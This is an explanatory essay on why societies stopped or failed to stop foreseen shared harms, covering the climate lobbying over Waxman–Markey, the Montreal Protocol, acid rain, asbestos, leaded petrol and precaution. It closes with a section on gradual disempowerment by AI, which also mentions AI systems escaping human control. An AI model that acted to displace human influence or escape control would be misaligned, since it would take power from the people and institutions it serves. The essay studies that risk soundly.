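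Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to the University of Chicago's *Lessons Learned from the Last Major U.S. Climate Bill*. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) used stock market data to estimate how much the bill would have raised or lowered each company's value, and found that companies with more to gain or lose spent more on lobbying.

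The expected winners spent more in total than the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode estimate that lobbying by both sides reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. They value the lost chance of preventing climate damage at $60 billion, more than 80 times what the companies spent.

This supports Olson's view that companies lobby when they have a lot at stake, but the companies weren't all on one side, and the opponents weren't all in the fossil fuel business. Jeff McMahon, writing about the study, lists FedEx, at $35.84 million, and Boeing, at $27.74 million, as the biggest spenders among the companies that stood to lose. Both depend heavily on jet fuel. American companies don't have to report how much they spend on each bill, so these figures probably include lobbying on other issues. FedEx, for example, was also fighting a change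 to labour law at the time.

The 13-point estimate also depends on a model of how companies choose their spending, and there is no vote without lobbying to check it against. Even if the estimate is right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. A deep recession had made voters wary of higher energy prices, and senators from coal states had separate reasons to oppose the bill. The estimate is good evidence that organised opposition lowered the bill's chances, but not that it decided the outcome.

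### Treaties, compensation or new industries

If free-riding is the main obstacle, governments need a way to make others contribute. In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a carbon price form a club and charge tariffs on imports from non-members. If organised opposition is the main obstacle, such a club could still fail, because each government must first persuade its own legislature to approve joining. Supporters of climate policy then need to compensate some opponents, divide them, or build up industries that would gain from the change.

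Waxman–Markey already gave some companies free permits, which they could use or sell. In Meng and Rode's model, giving out extra permits as compensation improved the bill's chances more when companies received them in proportion to their expected losses than when every company got the same number. emLab, the Santa Barbara research group that published a summary of the study, recommends this kind of targeting for future bills. But it means paying the companies that lobby hardest against a law, and the researchers acknowledge that voters may dislike it.

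Compensation can also go to workers. In 2018, Spain's government agreed with unions and companies to close most of the country's coal mines, and offered miners early retirement, retraining and investment in their towns. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found that the governing Socialists then did better in coal-mining areas than in similar places elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but Spain had few miners left by then, so the deal was cheap.

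In *Catalytic cooperation*, Hale (2018) gives a reason to start with countries that are already willing to act. He disputes the usual view that climate change is a tragedy of the commons, because countries want different things, some cuts bring local benefits such as cleaner air, and early action can make later action cheaper. German subsidies for solar panels made later action cheaper, and they also created a group of companies and panel owners who wanted the subsidies to continue.

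Such allies don't always win. Most of the factory investment that followed the US climate law of 2022 went to districts with Republican representatives, and 21 House Republicans publicly defended the law's energy tax credits in early 2025. Almost all of them voted that July for a bill that sharply cut the credits for wind and solar power. Credits for batteries and nuclear power were cut less, so the new industries may have saved part of the law.

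The two obstacles can also reinforce each other. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* argues that fossil fuel producers bear much of the cost of climate action and either pass it on to consumers or lobby to prevent it. When this lobbying succeeds in enough countries, governments behave as if they were free-riding, whatever their own view of the national interest. A treaty alone can't fix that. But the EU's new charge on carbon-intensive imports addresses both obstacles, because it puts pressure on foreign producers and protects European steelmakers who might otherwise oppose a higher carbon price.

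Outside climate policy, the main obstacle varies. Canada delayed cutting cod quotas after 1989 more because of resistance from people who depended on fishing than because of foreign free-riding. American limits on using antibiotics to promote livestock growth stalled for decades because farmers and drug companies had allies in Congress. Paying for new antibiotics is closer to the economists' model, because few companies would lose from a worldwide subscription and the main obstacle is free-riding between governments.

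## Which foreseen shared harms were stopped, and why?

Damage to the ozone layer posed both problems. Each country could leave others to prevent it, and the companies that made the damaging gases organised against limits. Governments still phased out nearly all of those gases.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, fridges and foam, would destroy some of this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions leave it unchanged.

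Many Americans quickly stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. The switch was easy because other propellants were cheaper. World production dipped, then grew again as companies used more CFCs in foam, cooling and electronics. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984, which weakened the case for doing more.

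In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. They signed about two weeks before researchers announced the aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

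### A treaty worth keeping alone

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett reproduces estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and count only American costs and benefits.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The US cuts CFCs alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Countries cut CFCs under the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

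Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born. Such estimates are very uncertain, but even if the benefits of acting alone were a sixtieth of the EPA's estimate, the cuts would still have been worth their cost. The United States therefore wasn't in a commons dilemma. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits, according to an estimate cited in Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

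The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a substitute. In 1986, while environmental groups were suing the EPA to force new limits, DuPont publicly backed an international agreement. US-only rules would have helped its European competitors.

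DuPont still resisted a complete ban. On 4 March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company had also seen a chance to sell more profitable substitutes. The scientific and commercial motives are hard to separate because the company had both at once.

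### How a trade ban can hold a treaty together

Joining was less obviously worthwhile for many other countries. Barrett has studied what makes an agreement self-enforcing, meaning that each party has reason to join and comply even though no higher authority can force it to.

Suppose ten identical countries use a harmful gas. Phasing it out costs a country 10 and benefits each of the ten, including itself, by 4. A country that acts alone therefore loses 6, but if all ten act, each gains 30.

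Now suppose some of them form a treaty whose members do whatever is best for the members as a group. If only two countries join, they won't phase out the gas, because each would gain 8 and pay 10. If three join, they will, because each gains 12. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop phasing out the gas, and the leaver would lose its net gain of 2. A fourth country is better off staying out, because it already gets 12 without paying, and as a member it would get 16 and pay 10, for a net gain of only 6. The treaty therefore stops at three members, and the ten countries together gain 90 instead of 300.

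In the models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), a treaty attracts many members mainly when it achieves little more than those countries would have achieved without it.

Trade restrictions can change that. Suppose members refuse to trade certain goods with non-members, and each country loses 3 for every country it can no longer trade with. The table shows what one country ends up with.

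| Other countries that join | No trade ban: stay out | No trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −33 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 | −12 |
| 5 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 36 | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Without the ban, a country always does better by 6 if it stays out. The ban makes joining better once six others have joined, which turns the commons dilemma into an assurance game. Countries may still not want to go first, but a treaty can remove that danger by taking effect only when enough of them have signed up. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

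The Montreal Protocol banned members from trading CFCs with non-members and from importing fridges and other products containing CFCs from them. The threat of these bans was believable because enforcing them cost members little and protected their own manufacturers. A similar ban for carbon dioxide would have to cover almost everything countries trade, so it would hurt the countries that imposed it much more.

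South Korea, which exported appliances and had been expanding its own CFC production, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Members had also agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The trade bans and payments came so close together that nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to countries' decisions to join.

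Some of the cuts needed neither. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied how much countries reduced CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the protocol required it. Richer countries cut more, which fits countries acting in their own interest. The treaty probably had most of its effect later, by turning partial cuts into a phase-out and bringing in countries that would otherwise have taken over production.

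### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that American government scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s.

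The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole, which peaked at about 27 million square kilometres, was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 10 to 20% larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000.

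In 2009, Newman and colleagues simulated a world with no treaty. They assumed that production of these gases would keep growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. No one can check that growth rate, and some countries would surely have acted without a treaty. But even much slower growth would have done great damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

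Negotiators exempted gases that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, from the protocol because they assumed that very little would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) now estimate that about 3.6% of production leaks, compared with the 0.5% usually assumed. If this leakage continues, it could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026), yet governments postponed a decision on it in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

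Atmospheric measurements make cheating easier to detect. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down.

### Using the ozone treaty against warming

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to cut HFC production and use by 80 to 85%, with deadlines from 2036 to 2047. So far 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified it, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

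Comparing HFCs with carbon dioxide is the closest this subject comes to an experiment. The two gases cause the same diffuse, delayed harm, and the same governments negotiate over both, but those governments accepted binding cuts only for HFCs. Far fewer companies make HFCs than emit carbon dioxide, and HFCs have substitutes for many uses. But HFCs also came under a treaty that already had a fund, trade rules and thirty years of trust, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

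The scale is different too. The Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, which is about sixteen months of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at the current rate. Compliance is uncertain for HFC-23, a by-product of making other gases, because scientists measure more of it in the air than countries' reported emissions would produce.

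The Multilateral Fund is also getting less money. It had a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that it would need at least $1.23 billion for the next three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years.

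### Acid rain

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall in rain hundreds of kilometres away. In 1967, the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén warned that sulphur from other countries was acidifying Scandinavian lakes and killing fish.

Throughout the 1980s, legislators from coal states in the United States blocked limits on the power station emissions that cause acid rain. Two changes in leadership in 1989 helped end the deadlock. George H. W. Bush, who had promised action on acid rain, became president, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power stations, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

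A 1990 law capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and gave their owners tradable permits, mostly for free. If one plant can cut a ton for $100 and another for $400, the first can cut an extra ton and sell its spare permit to the second for $250. Each owner is then $150 better off, and total emissions stay the same.

Power stations emitted 17.3 million US tons in 1980, 15.7 million in 1990, 11.2 million in 2000 and about 5 million in 2010. They met the law's final cap three years early. Official forecasts around 1990 put the yearly cost at roughly $2 billion to $6 billion, but most later studies put it between $1 billion and $2 billion.

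Trading accounts for only part of the fall in US sulphur dioxide emissions. Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero (1998) found that emissions were already falling before the trading programme began, mainly because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Later pollution rules and cheap natural gas caused much of the drop after 2005.

Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins (2013) point out that Congress acted mainly to protect lakes and forests, but nearly all the measurable benefit came from people breathing cleaner air, which prevented thousands of early deaths a year. The law's benefits exceeded its costs by much more than its supporters realized.

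European countries agreed in the Helsinki Protocol of 1985 to cut sulphur emissions or their flow across borders by 30% by 1993. A second protocol in 1994 set different targets for each country, based partly on how much acid its surroundings could absorb. Vigdis Vestreng and colleagues (2007) estimate that Europe's emissions fell from 55 million tonnes in 1980 to 15 million in 2004.

The first treaty, the Helsinki Protocol, may have contributed little to the fall in emissions. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) found that countries that ratified it cut their emissions substantially, but no more than they would have without the treaty. West Germany, for example, had already ordered its large power stations to install filters in 1983, after Germans became alarmed about their own dying forests. The finding fits Barrett's models, which predict that a treaty will change little if it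 requires little beyond what its members would do in their own interests.

### What the successes had in common

| | Ozone | US acid rain | Climate | Northern cod | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm spread thinly? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would the main benefits take decades? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Did opponents organise? | Yes, then split | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over farm use |
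| Were the producers or users few? | Yes | Fairly | No | No | No |
| Were substitutes cheap? | For most uses | Yes | Only recently, for some uses | No | Rarely |
| Could a large country gain by acting alone? | Yes, greatly | Yes | Only from modest cuts | Yes | Partly |

Diffuse harm and delayed benefits don't distinguish the harms that were stopped from those that weren't. Ozone depletion was stopped despite both, and the ozone layer will take most of a century to recover. Organised opposition doesn't distinguish them either, although it mattered that DuPont could sell the replacement for its own CFCs, whereas a coal mine can't sell a replacement for coal.

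Canada controlled almost the whole cod stock and would have gained a lot from protecting it, even acting alone, but that wasn't enough because Newfoundland's fishing towns had no other work to turn to. Of the possible explanations, the availability of cheap substitutes best fits which harms were stopped. Substitutes let people go on cooling food and generating electricity, so the losses from the new rules were small and fell on few people. Having few producers also made the rules easier to enforce.

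Five cases can't prove this. An irrelevant feature with an even chance of being present in each case would match all five outcomes by luck one time in 32. With six such features, the chance that at least one matches is about one in six. The risk of a false pattern is higher here, because people choose which features to compare after they know how each case ended, and entries such as "partly" leave room for judgement.

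### Were these simply easier problems?

Replacing the coolant in fridges is a much smaller task than replacing most of the world's energy supply, and the EPA's figures suggest that the United States would have wanted to eliminate CFCs even without a cleverly designed treaty. The Montreal Protocol therefore doesn't show that governments could have solved climate change in the 1990s by copying its text.

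But the problems looked harder beforehand than they do now. DuPont had shelved its search for CFC substitutes, and resumed serious work only when limits on CFCs became likely. Most forecasts of the cost of cutting sulphur emissions were too high. German subsidies helped lower the price of solar panels. These cases suggest that a problem's difficulty depends partly on what governments have already done about it.

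How easy a harm was to stop also can't explain when it was stopped. Cheap substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans existed in 1974, yet European manufacturers kept using CFCs in spray cans throughout the 1980s. Low-sulphur coal was available for years before Congress passed a law, and opposition from coal states accounts for much of the delay.

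## What do comparisons of many late responses show?

Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and governments took several times as long to deal with some other hazards. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos, mad cow disease and antibiotics in animal feed. A second volume, published in 2013, added 20 more case studies.

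For the first volume, the editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. They asked people with long experience of each hazard to write its history. Joseph Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on the ozone layer. Each author had to identify the first credible scientific warning, describe what the authorities did, weigh the costs and benefits, and draw lessons.

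According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the question about costs was the hardest to answer. Most authors were scientists rather than economists, and the gains and losses fell on different people. In the table, the asbestos dates come from Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, and most of the lead dates come from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

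| Hazard | First warning | First effective measure | Years between | Estimated cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Asbestos, UK | 1898: a factory inspector reports lung damage | 1984: licensing and stricter dust limits | 86 | In the Netherlands, 34,000 victims and about €19 billion |
| Lead paint, US | 1904: an Australian doctor reports that paint is poisoning children | 1971: ban on indoor use | 67 | No total |
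| Lead in petrol, US | 1922: a chemist warns of lead dust in busy streets | 1975: new cars start to need unleaded petrol | 53 | No total |
| Antibiotic growth promoters, EU | 1969: the Swann report | 1999: most are now banned | 30 | No total |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 | No total |

These lags depend on which response counts as effective. For asbestos in Britain, the lag is 33 years if measured to the first rules in 1931, and 101 years if measured to the complete ban in 1999.

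### Asbestos and the wait for proof

Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, wrote in 1898 that only reliable death statistics would prove the harm from asbestos, and that inspectors had no time to collect them. In 1906, a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the claim. By 1918, American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

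A British government study in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of people who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. The 1931 rules that followed covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-term workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a usually fatal cancer that can result from a few months of exposure.

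These diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so a study in 1955 mainly reflected dust exposure from the 1930s and earlier. Factories had become cleaner since then, and companies could say that the old results no longer applied. Nobody could prove them wrong for a few more decades, and by then the factories were cleaner still. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". It can delay action even if everyone is honest, because dust levels really have fallen.

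Gee and Greenberg put the cost of asbestos cancers in Europe at €400 billion, by valuing each of 400,000 expected deaths at €1 million. That is the cost of using asbestos, not of the delay in banning it. The Dutch figures in the table are more useful because they compare the actual ban in 1993 with a ban in 1965, which would have prevented about two-thirds of the expected cases. But they come from a study for Greenpeace, and a ban would have been harder in 1965 than in 1993. Substitutes existed for some uses by the 1940s and for most by the 1970s.

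### Lead in petrol, 1922 to 2021

In the early 1920s, Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Doctors already knew that lead damages the nervous system. After a chemist's warning in 1922, the US Surgeon General asked whether the company had considered public health. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

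In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and another 35 had severe symptoms. New York banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for May 1925.

At a meeting that lasted less than seven hours, industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said there was no evidence of danger to the public. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Other doctors argued that the companies should have to prove their product safe.

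Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive.

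Robert Kehoe, the leading researcher, ran a laboratory funded by the industry. He found lead in factory workers who didn't handle the additive, and later in Mexican villagers who lived far from any factory. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless. But the workers breathed the same factory air as their colleagues, and the villagers' food and utensils also contained lead, so he couldn't use either group to measure how much lead people carry without pollution. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists such as the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people had hundreds of times as much lead in their bodies as people did before the industrial revolution.

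Midgley had promoted an alternative to lead. In 1921, he drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, as the historian Bill Kovarik recounts in Needleman and Gee's chapter. By 1925, Midgley was calling lead the only material that would work. He expected alcohol made from farm waste to cost $2 a gallon, several times the price of petrol, so it wasn't an easy substitute. But the conference hardly discussed alternatives, although the Surgeon General had planned to spend two or three days on them.

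Lead disappeared from American petrol partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in the mid-1970s to meet limits on other pollutants. The new cars therefore needed unleaded petrol. The EPA also limited lead on health grounds, and companies challenged the limits in court and lost, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium.

Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, although part of the drop came from removing lead solder from food cans. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, observes that it took two years to put lead into petrol and about 60 to take it out. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

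### Twelve lessons

The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from the first 14 cases. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Lessons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and doubt | Expect surprises; monitor health and the environment for decades; act on reasonable grounds for concern | British officials cited a lack of evidence that cows pass mad cow disease to their calves, but research on this began only in 1989, three years after the disease was identified. |
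| Blind spots | Look for gaps in knowledge; bring disciplines together; check how people really use a product; listen to workers and local people | Asbestos researchers studied factories and neglected builders and insulation workers, who were at greater risk. |
| Independence | Keep regulators independent of interested parties; consider different groups' values; remove institutional obstacles | For 40 years, the industry funded all the research on leaded petrol. |
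| Alternatives | Question the claimed benefits as well as the risks; compare other ways of meeting the same need | Some oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s, but asbestos cartels slowed its spread. |

The agency found much the same problems again in 2013. According to BBC News' *Earlier action can cut EU's environmental risks*, it concluded that "bureaucratic silos" remained and that researchers still concentrated on well-known hazards.

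### Cases chosen because they went wrong

The European Environment Agency acknowledges that every case in the first volume is a "false negative", a hazard that governments wrongly treated as harmless. It also acknowledges that most of its authors had taken part in the events and held strong views. The environmental campaigner Meynen complains that the agency left climate change out of the first volume to avoid controversy. That choice made the selection problem worse, because a collection without disputed warnings will contain mostly warnings that proved right.

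Suppose a government receives 100 equally convincing warnings and can't tell which 20 will later prove right. A historian who studies only those 20 will conclude that the government should have acted on every one. But if each restriction costs $1 million, acting on all 100 warnings is worthwhile only if it prevents an average of more than $5 million of harm in each of the 20 real cases. The agency's histories can't show whether 2, 20 or 80 of every 100 such warnings prove right.

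In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk didn't exist.

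Only four of the 88 cases met this definition. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still inconclusive. In most of the others, no government had acted, critics had considered only one of several risks, or the action had created a different risk.

The four false alarms were American ones:

- In 1971, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
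- In 1976, the government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977, the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- For years, regulators were reluctant to allow companies to irradiate food to kill germs.

This is good evidence that critics have exaggerated the number of false alarms, but "four out of 88" makes them look rarer than they are. Among the conclusive cases, there were roughly four false alarms for every 30 real risks. The 88 cases also aren't a representative sample of regulations, because critics chose them.

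The definition also excludes some false alarms that caused harm. Many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, which much larger studies didn't find. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out because no government restricted the vaccine. But more than 1,000 people caught measles in an outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013, many of them children whose parents had refused the vaccine.

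Some inconclusive cases may also turn out to be false alarms. The European Environment Agency warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that mobile phones might cause head cancers. A 2024 review commissioned by WHO found, with moderate certainty, no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

Acting on a false alarm isn't always a bad decision. The swine flu programme cost about $135 million, while flu epidemics had cost the country $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If the vaccine could have prevented all the damage of an epidemic like the one in 1968, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 3.5%. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which killed some people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

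### Hindsight and failed predictions

A warning is easier to recognise once people know it was right. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. The people who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it.

The same bias can affect the dating of a warning. In *Climate change*, Grassl and Metz date the first credible warning about carbon dioxide to 1897, although Arrhenius had welcomed the prospect of warming a year earlier. Counting from 1897 instead of 1965 makes the response lag nearly 70 years longer.

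Other warnings were wrong. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but new crop varieties greatly increased harvests. In 1980, he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Adjusted for inflation, all five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because later researchers found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods of the twentieth century.

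Scarce metals also differ from most shared harms. When copper runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it and companies look for more. People who breathed lead from exhaust pipes couldn't charge drivers for it, so no rising price discouraged drivers from using leaded fuel. Failed predictions about metals are therefore a poor reason to dismiss warnings about pollution, but they do show why it is worth checking whether a forecast allows for people's responses.

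### What moved policy on tobacco, climate and resistance

Comparing a success with less successful cases partly avoids the selection problem. In *Global action on antimicrobial resistance*, Pitchforth, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared policy on antimicrobial resistance and climate change with tobacco control, which they consider a relative success.

Researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General endorsed it in 1964. Early campaigns had little political support, partly because tobacco taxes brought in a lot of money. Bans on smoking in public became easier to defend with evidence that smoke also harms other people, including a 1981 Japanese study that found more lung cancer among the wives of smokers. In 2003, governments adopted a binding tobacco treaty, based largely on measures that several rich countries already had. Ireland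 banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022.

The IPCC gave governments a shared account of the evidence on climate change, though its need for consensus made its reports cautious. Low-carbon industries later gave some companies a reason to support stricter rules. Doctors and vets had discussed antibiotic resistance separately for decades before reviews such as O'Neill's helped put it on the international agenda.

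Pitchforth and colleagues suggest presenting antibiotic misuse as a harm to other people's right to effective drugs. But they note that smoking is easier to see than antibiotic misuse, so social pressure may work less well on patients than on smokers. Smokers also protect their own health by quitting, whereas a patient who gives up a useful antibiotic may not benefit at all. Success with tobacco is therefore weak evidence that changing attitudes would solve a commons dilemma.

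*What and how can we learn from complex global problems* (Pitchforth, Ali and colleagues, 2023) bases its comparison on a review of histories, eight interviews and two workshops in London. The researchers asked participants to advise an imaginary government in 2030, in a scenario that included a star footballer's death from a drug-resistant infection. Participants stressed better data, cooperation between sectors and public engagement, but concluded that information alone probably wouldn't change behaviour enough. These are informed opinions rather than tests of what works, and the researchers caution against looking to history for neat answers.

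### Which lessons hold up?

The criticism weakens the case for monitoring least, because monitoring is useful whether a warning is right or wrong. It could have exposed the harm from leaded petrol decades earlier, and it has since made the feared harm from mobile phones look less likely. The case also doesn't depend on hindsight, since Deane saw the need for death statistics in 1898 and the lead committee asked for more research in 1926.

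Looking for alternatives also remains sensible, because a cheap substitute reduces the loss from a false alarm. If each restriction in the example above cost 0.2 instead of 1, acting on all 100 warnings would be worthwhile as long as the average real harm was more than 1.

The lead and asbestos cases strongly support independent research, but people who issue warnings can also have a stake in the answer. Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on lead, was one of the main scientists in the dispute over it. Having a funder with no stake in either result would be better than simply replacing the industry's experts with its critics.

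Acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" is the least well supported as a general rule, because we can't tell from the cases how often such concern is justified. The argument for acting early is strongest when the harm is hard to undo. Lead from petrol is still in the soil, whereas the United States was able to drop its saccharin warning label in 2000.

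## What is gradual disempowerment by AI, and could people see it happening?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI systems replace them, without any sudden takeover. Some AI researchers think this could happen. No test shows how much influence people have over their economy or government in the way a blood test shows how much lead a child has absorbed.

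*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Most warnings about AI instead concern systems that escape human control or that criminals misuse.

### How institutions could stop needing people

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore people's interests completely. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this need is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

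Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to other ones. AI may eventually do almost all mental work better and more cheaply, and competition would push companies to hand over decisions as well as tasks. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, which gives companies a strong reason to make what people want. That reason would weaken as people earned less from work and had less power as customers.

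A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. It could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, with machines that don't. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and didn't find this. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, but it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

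Culture has always needed people to pass it on, so ideologies that destroyed their own communities tended to die out. If AI systems create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

Each of these changes could make the others worse. For example, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Even a sensible remedy could move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would come to depend on a state that no longer needed them.

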